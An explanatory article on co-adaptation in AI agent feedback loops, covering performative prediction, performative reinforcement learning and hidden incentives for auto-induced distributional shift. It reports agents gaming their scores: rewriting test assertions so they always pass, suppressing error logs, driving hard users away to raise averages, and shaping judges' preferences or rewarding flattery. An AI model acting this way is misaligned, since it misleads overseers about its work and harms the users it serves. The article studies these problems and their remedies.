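# Co-adaptation in agent feedback loops: when an agent's actions change the environment that later feedback is computed from

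## How an agent's actions come back in its own score

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and observes some of the results. Many current agents run on a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next, which developers connect to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a customer database. Developers train and compare these agents by their scores. When an agent works in a live setting, its actions can change the users, files, tests or other programs that its next score depends on. This weakens developers' usual assumption that a score is an outside measurement. Co-adaptation occurs when the agent and the source of its feedback each change in response to the other. The agent's score may then rise even though it does its task no better.

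### The parts of the loop

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the basic terms in the usual language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It has a set of states, and a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The agent sees only an observation of the state. Its policy $\pi$ turns the history of observations, actions and rewards so far into a probability for each possible next action. A reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ returns a number $r_t$ at every step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

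$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

An evaluator is whatever turns behaviour into a score, such as a person, a test suite, a learned reward model (a network that predicts people's ratings) or another language model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^\star$ for what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the evaluator's score, and call the difference $r^\star - \tilde{r}$ the proxy gap. Reward hacking means exploiting this gap to get a high score through behaviour the designer did not want.

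An agent can hack a reward that leaves out part of the goal, even if the evaluator never changes. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt a set of classic safety tasks as text and gave them to language-model agents. The agents collected high observed reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective, and further training on the observed reward widened the gap.

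Co-adaptation is a second way an agent's score can diverge from its goal. The state $s_t$ includes everything in the environment, such as a user's patience, the test files and the log that a grader will read. An action that changes those parts of the state changes later rewards, and the equation for $J(\pi)$ does not distinguish such an action from honest work. Static evaluation keeps those parts fixed by scoring the agent on inputs and criteria that do not change in response to it.

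*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) draws the basic loop as agent, action, real environment, feedback and agent improvement, and contrasts it with learning from static data such as expert demonstrations, which cannot respond to anything the learner does. For the present subject it helps to give the change in the environment its own place:

action → changed environment → new feedback → changed behaviour → next action

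Suppose an agent that answers support requests sends a short, generic reply to a complicated request, and the customer stops writing in. At the end of the month, the company averages the ratings of the customers who did write in, and the average has gone up. The company keeps this version of the agent, or trains the next version on its transcripts, and generic replies become more common.

No one in that chain, including the agent, has to intend the result. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), an agent built on a 35-billion-parameter model, was audited for reward hacking by its developers, who traced what they found mainly to defects in task data and evaluation infrastructure. They saw less sign of strategic deception by the model, but they limit that conclusion to models of this size.

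### A hundred users

Suppose the support agent serves 100 users. Sixty have easy requests, and the agent satisfies 90% of them. Forty have hard requests, and it satisfies 50% of them. Now suppose its conduct drives away 30 of the users with hard requests, but the agent serves the rest as well as before.

| Who counts | Satisfied users | Users in the count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, before anyone leaves | 54 + 20 = 74 | 100 | 74% |
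| The users who remain | 54 + 5 = 59 | 70 | 84.3% |
| A replay on the original users | 54 + 20 = 74 | 100 | 74% |
| All original users, with the lost ones as failures | 54 + 5 = 59 | 100 | 59% |

The live score rises by ten points only because the mix of users changed, with easy users going from 60% of the total to about 86%. A replay on the original 100 users correctly shows that the agent's skill has not improved, but it misses the harm because it still includes the 30 users who left. Only the last row reflects that 15 people who used to get satisfactory help no longer get any. That row also depends on a judgement, since counting the lost users as failures makes sense if the agent drove them away but much less sense if they moved abroad.

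*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Its main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users or driving some of them away so that the remaining clicks are easier to predict.

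The departures need no dramatic cause. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model users who leave when a system serves them badly. In their notation the expected number of users from group $k$ in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's error rate, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that error rate, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. In the simplest version users leave in proportion to the errors they meet, so $\nu(x) = 1 - x$. Apply that rule to the 100 users, with no new arrivals and an agent that never changes. After one round 54 easy and 20 hard users remain, and the score is 79.2%. After two it is 83.2%, and after three 85.9%, by which time the agent has lost more than half its users.

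That is only half a loop, because the agent does not change. Hashimoto and colleagues complete the loop by simulating a classifier that is repeatedly retrained on data from its users. It serves two groups of 1,000 users each and starts with similar, high accuracy on both. Chance fluctuations leave slightly fewer data points from one group, so the retrained classifier favours the other, and more of the neglected group leave. After 500 rounds, the neglected group has almost vanished from the data. The simulation is simplified, but the groups are treated nearly equally at the start, so an unfair start cannot explain the eventual imbalance.

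### Four things an agent can change

Losing users changes the population an agent serves. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this a sampling feedback loop in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They explain that the loop is hard to notice because it also removes evidence of the problem. For example, when non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that works poorly for them, it no longer receives the recordings that would have revealed the fault.

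An agent can also change the preferences of the people who judge it, so that the same users come to want or approve of different things. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a false news story makes people rate it as more accurate, which presumably raises their later interest in such stories. They add that using human feedback doesn't automatically prevent this problem, since an agent can score well with human judges by making them easier to please. Preference change alters the response to a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, whereas population change alters the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$.

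An agent can change its score without influencing people by altering artefacts, meaning the tests, logs and memory files that a scorer reads. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites the assertions in a software test so that they always hold, or suppresses the error log that would have exposed a failure. An agent could also affect its score through a notes file that it writes and a later grader consults. The closest concept in the older literature is Pagan and colleagues' feature feedback loop, in which a decision changes an observable proxy for a trait rather than the trait itself. In their example, a person's credit score changes after a loan.

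The remaining route is through other systems that learn. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, covers settings in which several agents and their environment put adaptive pressure on one another, whether as rivals, collaborators or members of an organisation. A learned judge is another such system if its developers retrain it on the agent's outputs. Unlike a rewritten test, which stays as the agent left it, a rival or a retrained judge keeps changing, partly in response to the agent's latest behaviour. A measurement of the pair can therefore be out of date before anyone uses it.

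Pagan and colleagues derived five loops by splitting automated decisions, such as lending and hiring, into stages and asking which stage the decision feeds back into. They then checked the scheme against 24 papers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates the five loops and checks them against 27 papers. Both works claim completeness only for the cases they found. The systems they studied mostly make one decision per person. A language-model agent takes many actions in a row, and a single action like the one in the support example can simultaneously shrink the user population, worsen the remaining users' attitudes and leave a misleading log.

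### Three timescales

The fastest loop runs within a single task. As described in *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives an instruction $u$ and an observation $w_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a new observation $w_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1})$. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout, but its behaviour can still drift as the record of earlier attempts grows. Reward hacking that develops this way is called in-context reward hacking.

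During training, rewards change the policy's weights, so the policy can learn to take an early action that is rewarded only because of its effect on a later score. This is multi-step reward hacking. Developers also change the environment on purpose during training. Li and colleagues describe training environments that make tasks harder as the agent improves, so that the tasks stay hard enough to teach it something. In such an environment, the agent may be improving even if its success rate is flat. Elsewhere, a rising success rate may not reflect any real progress.

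The loop across deployments takes weeks or months. A company releases an agent, people and other software adjust to it, and the company trains the next version on the resulting data. This process may reach performative stability, where the policy is the best response to the environment its deployment produces. This loop is probably the hardest of these to study, since researchers seldom have a comparable user population that was never exposed to the agent.

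A safeguard at one timescale can leave the others unprotected. For example, freezing the weights after release stops further learning from reward, but it doesn't keep users from leaving or prevent drift within a long task.

### When changing the environment is the task

An agent's influence on its environment is not a fault in itself. People deploy coding agents to change files. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the system changes its own data by making its predictions false. That change is the system's purpose, but a company that scored it only on how many predicted crashes took place would penalise it for preventing them.

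In the lending case in Pagan and colleagues, a lender judges an applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the default then seems to confirm the judgement. The warning system also changes the outcome it predicts, but towards what everyone wanted rather than towards agreement with the forecast.

Whether a higher score reflects better work depends on how the agent's actions raised it, not on how much they changed the environment. A coding agent can raise its score by repairing a faulty function so that a test passes, or by editing the test and leaving the function broken. Editing a test is sometimes part of the job, though, because the test may be wrong or a requested redesign may have made it obsolete. A rule against editing tests would therefore forbid some good work, but if edits are allowed, someone has to judge each one by a standard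 the agent did not write.

### How the Fudan survey divides the problem

Wang and colleagues use the word co-adaptation for two different processes, which they do not compare directly. The first, evaluator-policy co-adaptation, is one of three forces in their general account of reward hacking, along with the compression of complex human aims into a simple score and the strength of the optimisation against that score. Developers find a weakness in the evaluator and try to fix it by retraining the reward model, strengthening the judge or adding adversarial examples. They then optimise the policy against the revised evaluator. The policy adapts to the repair, and the hacking may change form or become better hidden instead of ending.

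Environmental co-adaptation appears later, among the causes of reward hacking in agents. The agent's actions change its later inputs, and each changed input gives it another chance to exploit a small flaw in the specification, even if the evaluator stays the same. The support example is environmental because the set of people whose ratings are averaged changes while the rating formula does not. It would become evaluator-policy co-adaptation if the company noticed the problem, changed the formula, and trained the agent against the new one.

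The survey's remedies for agents include process-level verification, which covers rewards for individual tool calls and, for code, formal verification with systems such as AlphaVerus and ProofWright that aim to prove a program correct. Under dynamic oversight, it lists advanced language models that critique the agent as it works, so that supervision can follow the agent's changing strategies. Under remedies for deception, it lists MONA, a training method that limits how far ahead the agent optimises and relies on an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later.

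These labels are looser than usual. Process oversight usually means judging the steps an agent takes, as well as or instead of the final result, but a proof of correctness concerns the finished program. Dynamic oversight usually means updating the criteria, tests or judges as the agent's behaviour changes, but a critic that comments at every step may apply the same criteria throughout. Neither remedy would automatically correct the 84.3%. A step-by-step reviewer could catch the curt reply that drove a customer away if the reviewer counted curtness as a fault. A reviewer who joined afterwards and read only the conversations of the 70 remaining users would find little wrong.

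Researchers and developers have proposed five broad responses. The first is to retrain on the data that each deployment produces until further retraining no longer changes the policy. The second is to give the agent no credit in training for making its users or its later inputs easier to score well on. The third is to keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. *Occamy-1.0*, for example, adds the grading files only after sealing the agent's process. The fourth is to train the evaluator alongside the agent, so that the policy isn't trained against fixed blind spots. The fifth is to evaluate groups of agents together, because agents that adapt to one another may do things that no test of a single agent would reveal.

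## The case for retraining until the loop settles

A company whose data change after every model release usually retrains on the newest data, then has to retrain again after the next release. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) argue that this cycle can end. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to another road, and they treat such responses as part of the learning problem. If people respond to each model in a regular way, retraining may reach performative stability, and the company could then stop retraining.

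### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that appears once a company deploys the model with parameters $\theta$, so it describes auto-induced distributional shift as a function of the model. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. For an agent that earns rewards, the loss is the reward with its sign reversed. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

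$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The performative optimum $\theta_{PO}$ is the model with the lowest performative risk. It is hard to find, because changing $\theta$ changes both the model and the data, and the company usually doesn't know the map $\mathcal{D}$. Performative stability is a different requirement. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is stable if

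$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

which means that no other model would do better on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ has already produced. The data that a rival model would have produced don't enter the comparison.

Perdomo and colleagues formalise retraining as repeated risk minimisation. In round $t$ the company deploys $\theta_t$ and collects data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. It then finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data and deploys it next as $\theta_{t+1}$. A model is stable if this step leaves it unchanged.

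The framework assumes the map stays fixed, so deploying the same model in March and in September must produce the same data. This assumption would fail if the 30 users (of 100) that the support agent drove away did not return after the company restored an older version.

### A promotion agent

Suppose an agent chooses how intensely to promote a product. At intensity $\theta$ and demand $z$, it earns $\theta z - \theta^2/2$, where $\theta^2/2$ is the cost of promotion. Mean demand is $1 + 0.25\theta$, so promotion raises demand.

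Each time the company retrains the agent, it treats the latest demand as fixed, and the best intensity for demand $z$ is $\theta = z$. With no promotion, demand is 1, so the first retraining sets the intensity to 1. Demand then rises to 1.25, so the second retraining raises the intensity to 1.25, and the third raises it to 1.3125. The intensity approaches 4/3, where demand is also 4/3 and retraining changes nothing. At that intensity, the agent earns 8/9, or about 0.889.

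An agent that counted its own effect on demand would instead maximise

$$\theta(1 + 0.25\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 = \theta - \tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2.$$

It would choose $\theta = 2$, the performative optimum, and earn 1.0.

The extra 0.111 comes entirely from steering demand. If demand stayed at 4/3, raising the intensity from 4/3 to 2 would cut the reward from 0.889 to 0.667. The higher intensity gives a higher reward only because it raises demand to 1.5, which adds 0.333. Retraining would also move the agent away from this optimum. A company that deployed $\theta = 2$ would see demand of 1.5, conclude that the agent was promoting too hard, and cut the intensity to 1.5, then to 1.375, and so on back towards 4/3.

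The stable agent also steers demand. Demand at the stable point is a third higher than it would be with no promotion, even though the company ignored this effect each time it chose an intensity.

### When retraining settles

In the example, each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 4/3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the environment responds weakly enough.

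Their proof follows a change through one round of retraining. Take two models whose parameters are a distance of 1 apart. The environment is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if the data from these models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the data or the parameters, so the difference in data changes the gradient by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and then a change of $\varepsilon\beta$ in the gradient moves the lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ apart. If

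$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

the distance shrinks in every round, and retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. In the promotion example $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so the distance shrinks fourfold each time.

Suppose demand is $1 + 1.1\theta$, which is beyond the threshold. Retraining then gives intensities of 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on, growing without limit, because each campaign raises demand enough to justify a bigger one.

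A weak response from the environment does not guarantee that retraining will settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum always lies at one end of the allowed range. When the data changes sign, the minimum moves to the opposite end, and retraining swings between $-1$ and $1$ forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In another counterexample, an event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half, as if any higher forecast prompted someone to prevent it. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

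These cases show that retraining can fail when the theorem's conditions don't hold, but they don't show that it always will. Still, the theorem gives little direct assurance about language-model agents, because their training loss isn't strongly convex in the network's weights. Perdomo and colleagues' experiment is a simulation in which loan applicants change features, such as their number of credit lines, to suit a lender's classifier. The researchers choose how strongly the applicants respond.

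### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every performative optimum, where $L_z$ bounds how fast the loss can change with the data. They take this as evidence that stable models are often nearly optimal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), two of whom had worked on the original paper, object in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that $L_z$ is often so large that the bound rules nothing out. In the promotion example, $L_z$ is the highest intensity the company allows. With a cap of 4, the bound is 2, but the true distance is 0.667.

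The gap grows quickly as demand becomes easier to move. The table replaces the 0.25 in the promotion example with other values.

| Sensitivity of demand | Stable intensity | Reward when stable | Optimal intensity | Reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.617 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.889 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.389 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.125 | as high as allowed | no limit without a cap |

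Retraining converges in all four rows. In the last row, however, more promotion always pays, and retraining stops at 2.5 regardless.

Miller and colleagues use the same reward to construct a worse case, in which there is no demand without promotion. Let demand be $0.6\theta$. An agent that starts at an intensity of 1 retrains to 0.6, then 0.36, and converges to 0. Its reward once demand has responded is $0.1\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, so the agent ends up at the worst intensity available even though every step was the best choice for the demand the company had just seen. Widening the range of allowed intensities can make the shortfall arbitrarily large.

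Their remedy is for the company to estimate how the data change with the model, then pick the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. In the promotion example, it would try several intensities, learn the figure of 0.25 and choose an intensity of 2. They prove that performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, which is half the threshold for retraining, and if the data respond to mixtures of models in a well-behaved way. Convexity ensures that the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. For some simple kinds of response, performative risk is convex however strong the response is.

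### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's policy governs a long series of actions, unlike a promotion intensity, which is a single number. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework by letting both the rewards $r_\pi$ and the transition probabilities $P_\pi$ depend on the deployed policy $\pi$. The expected return of policy $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ produces is $V_{\pi'}^{\pi}$. The performatively optimal policy maximises $V_{\pi}^{\pi}$. A policy $\pi_S$ is stable if no other policy has a higher expected return in the environment that $\pi_S$ produces.

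A stable policy can differ from the best one even when there is only one state. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent picks action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an agent that chooses $a$ a quarter of the time averages 0.525, because choosing $a$ occasionally raises the reward for $b$. Retraining would make the agent stop choosing $a$, since $b$ has the higher reward whenever $\theta > 0$.

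Retraining a policy can also make it switch abruptly. Suppose a navigation agent divides drivers between two equally good roads, and the reward for using a road is 1 minus the share of drivers on it. If everyone is on the first road, the second looks better, so the retrained agent sends everyone there. The next retraining sends them all back.

Mandal and colleagues prevent this with regularisation, a penalty that makes the best policy change gradually as the environment changes. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and subtract $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert_2^2$ from the return. Because the total of $d$ is fixed, the penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its behaviour evenly. In the two-road example, if $\lambda = 2$ and each round is judged alone, the share of drivers on the first road goes from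 1 to 0.25, 0.625 and 0.4375, and settles at 0.5. If one road were much better, some drivers would still take the worse one under the same penalty, so the agent gives up some reward for stability.

The penalty that their theorem requires can be enormous. For $S$ states and sensitivities $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ of the rewards and transitions, it needs

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

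where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. With ten states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda$ must be about two million, which would swamp a return of at most 10. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and practice is kinder. Mandal and colleagues simulated a learner that steers a character across a grid while other agents can pay to override its moves. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining settled unless the others responded very abruptly to changes in the learner's policy.

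A learner that has only samples observes the changed environment only through its own behaviour. The convergence proof then assumes that the deployed policy at least sometimes visits every situation and action that the best policy would use. If users have left, the agent has no such data about them.

In this model the environment finishes responding before the next retraining. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), each environment depends on the previous one as well as on the new policy. Suppose demand for the promoted product closes half the remaining gap to its new level each month. If the intensity rises from 0 to 1, that new level is 1.25, but demand is only 1.125 after one month and about 1.22 after three. A company that retrains monthly therefore fits its agent to demand that is still changing. Rank and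 colleagues study a method that keeps the policy fixed for several rounds and retrains on data from the last one. It needs fewer retrainings, though it may take more rounds in total. Their own variant also uses data from the earlier rounds, with more samples from recent ones, and so needs fewer samples per round.

That variant settled fastest in their simulations. They measured the distance from each run's own final behaviour, so the result concerns how quickly the loop settles, not how much reward the agent gets. They also assume that an environment under a constant policy ends up in the same state whatever state it started in, which again excludes users who leave for good.

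Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for an optimal policy rather than a stable one. Their algorithm tries pairs of policies on opposite sides of the current one, compares their rewards in the environments they produce, and moves in the better direction. In the promotion example, an agent at 4/3 would try 1.43 and 1.23, find rewards of about 0.920 and 0.853 once demand had responded, and move up towards 2. Chen and Huang claim the first proof that an algorithm reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. The proof requires a regulariser strong enough to outweigh the environment's response, and the policy is optimal only for the regularised problem. In a simulation, their algorithm also did better than retraining.

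The number of policies the method has to test grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many tests. That may be acceptable in a simulator. With a live agent, each test means deploying a policy to people for long enough to see how they respond, and the company would in effect be measuring how easily it can steer them.

### Stability without a limit on the response

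All the convergence results so far assume that small changes to a model produce small changes in the data, which is often false. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The students' actual chances jump at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can change the outcome. The paper also cites a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when the data respond too strongly to the model. No one knows an efficient method for solving PPAD-hard problems, many of which are about equilibria.

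Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by allowing the company to deploy a random mixture of models. They start from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a model in each round and only then receives the loss. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret tends to zero. They prove that if a company runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among the deployed models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, no single model would have done better on the resulting data by more than $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$ in expectation, which makes the mixture approximately stable.

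The theorem holds however strongly or abruptly people respond, because no-regret algorithms have guarantees even against an opponent who sees each choice before setting the loss. People who respond to a deployed model are at worst such an opponent.

The result also changes retraining to mean training on all the data so far. In the example where forecasts of 0 and 1 alternate forever, the company retrains on only the latest data. If it uses all the data, starting from a forecast of 0, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. For strongly convex losses, the shortfall from stability after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $(1 + \log T)/T$. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which could cover cases where users left for good.

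In the forecasting example the mixture also approaches the performative optimum, but Farina and Perdomo say this isn't true in general. Regret compares models on the data that the company's own deployments produced, so it leaves out the better data that a different model might have produced. The algorithms they use to get low regret also need convex losses, which large neural networks don't have.

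### Whether anyone wanted the influence

Even a performative optimum is optimal only under the company's loss function. In the promotion example, the agent gets the same reward whether people buy because it told them about something useful or because it wore them down.

Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows how a forecaster can improve its score by influencing the outcome, even as its forecasts become less accurate. Suppose an event has a 70% chance when the forecast is 50%, and each ten-point rise in the forecast adds two points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, because the event then happens 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%, although the event then happens only about 77% of the time. Its expected error is lower because it makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. If the event is a loan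 default, the forecast with the better score also causes more defaults.

A defender of the framework could reply that the loss can include anything, so a company that cares about harm to its customers should include that harm. This works for the optimum. Suppose each unit of demand above 1 does 2 units of harm because customers are buying things they don't need. Subtracting this harm from the promotion agent's reward lowers the optimal intensity from 2 to 1.

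The stable intensity is still 4/3, because the company takes demand as given at each retraining and so treats the harm as a constant. Retraining therefore leaves out the harm from influence for the same reason that it leaves out the gain, and the stable agent raises demand without any incentive to do so. For the added term to affect its choice of intensity, the company has to predict its influence, as Miller and colleagues recommend. Someone also has to decide how large the harm is and whether a changed taste counts as harm at all.

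### When users choose the training data

Retraining can also introduce a goal that no one wrote down. People tend to publish or reuse the language model outputs that worked for them, and developers train later models on text that includes those outputs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on outputs selected this way is a form of reinforcement learning.

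The core of the argument is short. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts a model along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which makes an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ more likely in proportion to its reward $R$. Let $R$ be 1 for outputs that users keep and 0 for the rest. The discarded outputs drop out, and what remains points in the same direction as ordinary training to imitate the kept outputs. Outputs kept from earlier versions of the model fit the same scheme with a weight equal to the earlier model's probability of producing them divided by the current model's. Developers who think they are only updating their data are thus rewarding whatever led users to keep an output.

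Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. In one domain, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program checked each plan, and the researchers trained the next version on the correct ones, keeping only the shortest when they had several for the same puzzle. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% in two domains and by 401% in the third. They trained and tested on the same puzzles, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to repeat lucky solutions. But the fifth generation also found much longer plans. In the block puzzles, many of its plans ran to 35 steps, while the original model's mostly stopped at 20.

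The checking program was accurate and never changed, so a higher score in this experiment meant more correct plans. Users are less reliable judges, and a deployed model can affect what they keep. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the implicit reward could conflict with a model's safety training, and that a bias in selection could build up over generations. For example, if users tended to keep flattering answers, the process would reward flattery, and retraining until the model stopped changing would not correct it.

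## The case for removing the gain from influence

Repeated retraining led the promotion agent to raise demand by a third, although the company had never rewarded it for doing so. If the company had rewarded that effect, the agent would have raised demand by half. Some researchers therefore think training should give an agent no credit for changing the users, files or judges that its score depends on. An agent trained this way may still change them by accident, but it won't learn to change them to raise its score.

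### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues made this case in 2020, using a set of terms for how a learner relates to an incentive. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if the learner would not. A learner pursues the incentive when it does behave that way.

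In the recommender example, the recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. The training method hides this incentive unless it connects recommendations with the later mix of users. Even if the method reveals the incentive, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it can't predict which recommendations would make people leave.

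This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If training hides the incentive to drive people away, a bigger recommender trained for longer shouldn't do so either, but if the recommender just hasn't learned how, a bigger one might. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change people's interests may still change them, for example by showing someone a good argument. Krueger and colleagues often prefer such a recommender to one with an incentive to keep preferences as they are, which would also resist natural changes of mind.

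### A shortcut in a prediction task

In the first unit test, a learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. Both have mean zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, and the variance of $y_1$ is $s\sigma^2$, where the state $s$ is either 0 or 1. The learner gets no inputs, so the intended prediction is zero for both numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the state is 0 at the next step, which makes $y_1$ exactly zero.

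Let $\sigma^2 = 1$, and let the loss at each step be the sum of the two squared errors. Predicting $c$ for a number with mean zero and variance $v$ gives an average loss of $v + c^2$. Honest prediction, starting with $s = 1$, therefore has an average loss of $1 + 1 = 2.00$ per step. A learner that predicts just above 0.5 for $y_2$ has an average loss of about $1 + 1.25 = 2.25$ at the first step. The variance of $y_1$ then vanishes, so the average loss falls to about 1.25 at each later step. The total is about 3.50 over two steps, against 4.00 for honest prediction, and about 13.50 over ten steps, against 20.00. The learner has become worse at predicting $y_2$ and no better at predicting $y_1$, for which it still predicts zero.

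Ordinary gradient descent misses this shortcut because it changes each prediction to reduce the error at the current step. If the prediction for $y_2$ is $c$, the expected error rises with $c$ at a rate of $2c$ in either state, so training always pushes $c$ towards zero. The benefit of a high prediction comes one step later, when training treats the state as fixed, as the company in the promotion example did with demand.

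Population-based training can find the shortcut. This method trains many learners in parallel and ranks them after every $T$ steps, here by their loss on the last step. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. If a few high values of $y_2$ push one learner's prediction above 0.5, its error on $y_1$ disappears at the next step. It then ranks near the top, and the method copies its prediction to other learners. Because the method selects learners only by their loss, it can spread a useful side effect even if no gradient pointed toward it.

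Krueger and colleagues' learners almost never failed the unit tests without this outer layer of selection, but large populations often failed with it. Short intervals made failure more likely because selection happened more often, and large populations made it more likely because they contained more outliers.

Some learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so that selection compared only their current losses. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner's predictions are correlated from one step to the next. A learner that predicts above 0.5 now probably also did so a step ago, so it tends to be in the easy state and have a low loss.

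The researchers checked this explanation in a second test, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. If it cooperated last time, it now gets 0 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. If it defected, the rewards are −1 and −0.5. Defecting therefore earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers wanted an agent that considers only the current reward, so cooperation counts as failure. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with a discount factor of zero and no outer selection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still cooperated most of the time. They had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, and without those conditions the agent always defected. Even so, the runs show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

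### When selection reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the recommender puts an article at the top for a user, users of that type become more interested in similar articles. The more the top article interests users, the more often they come back. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster.

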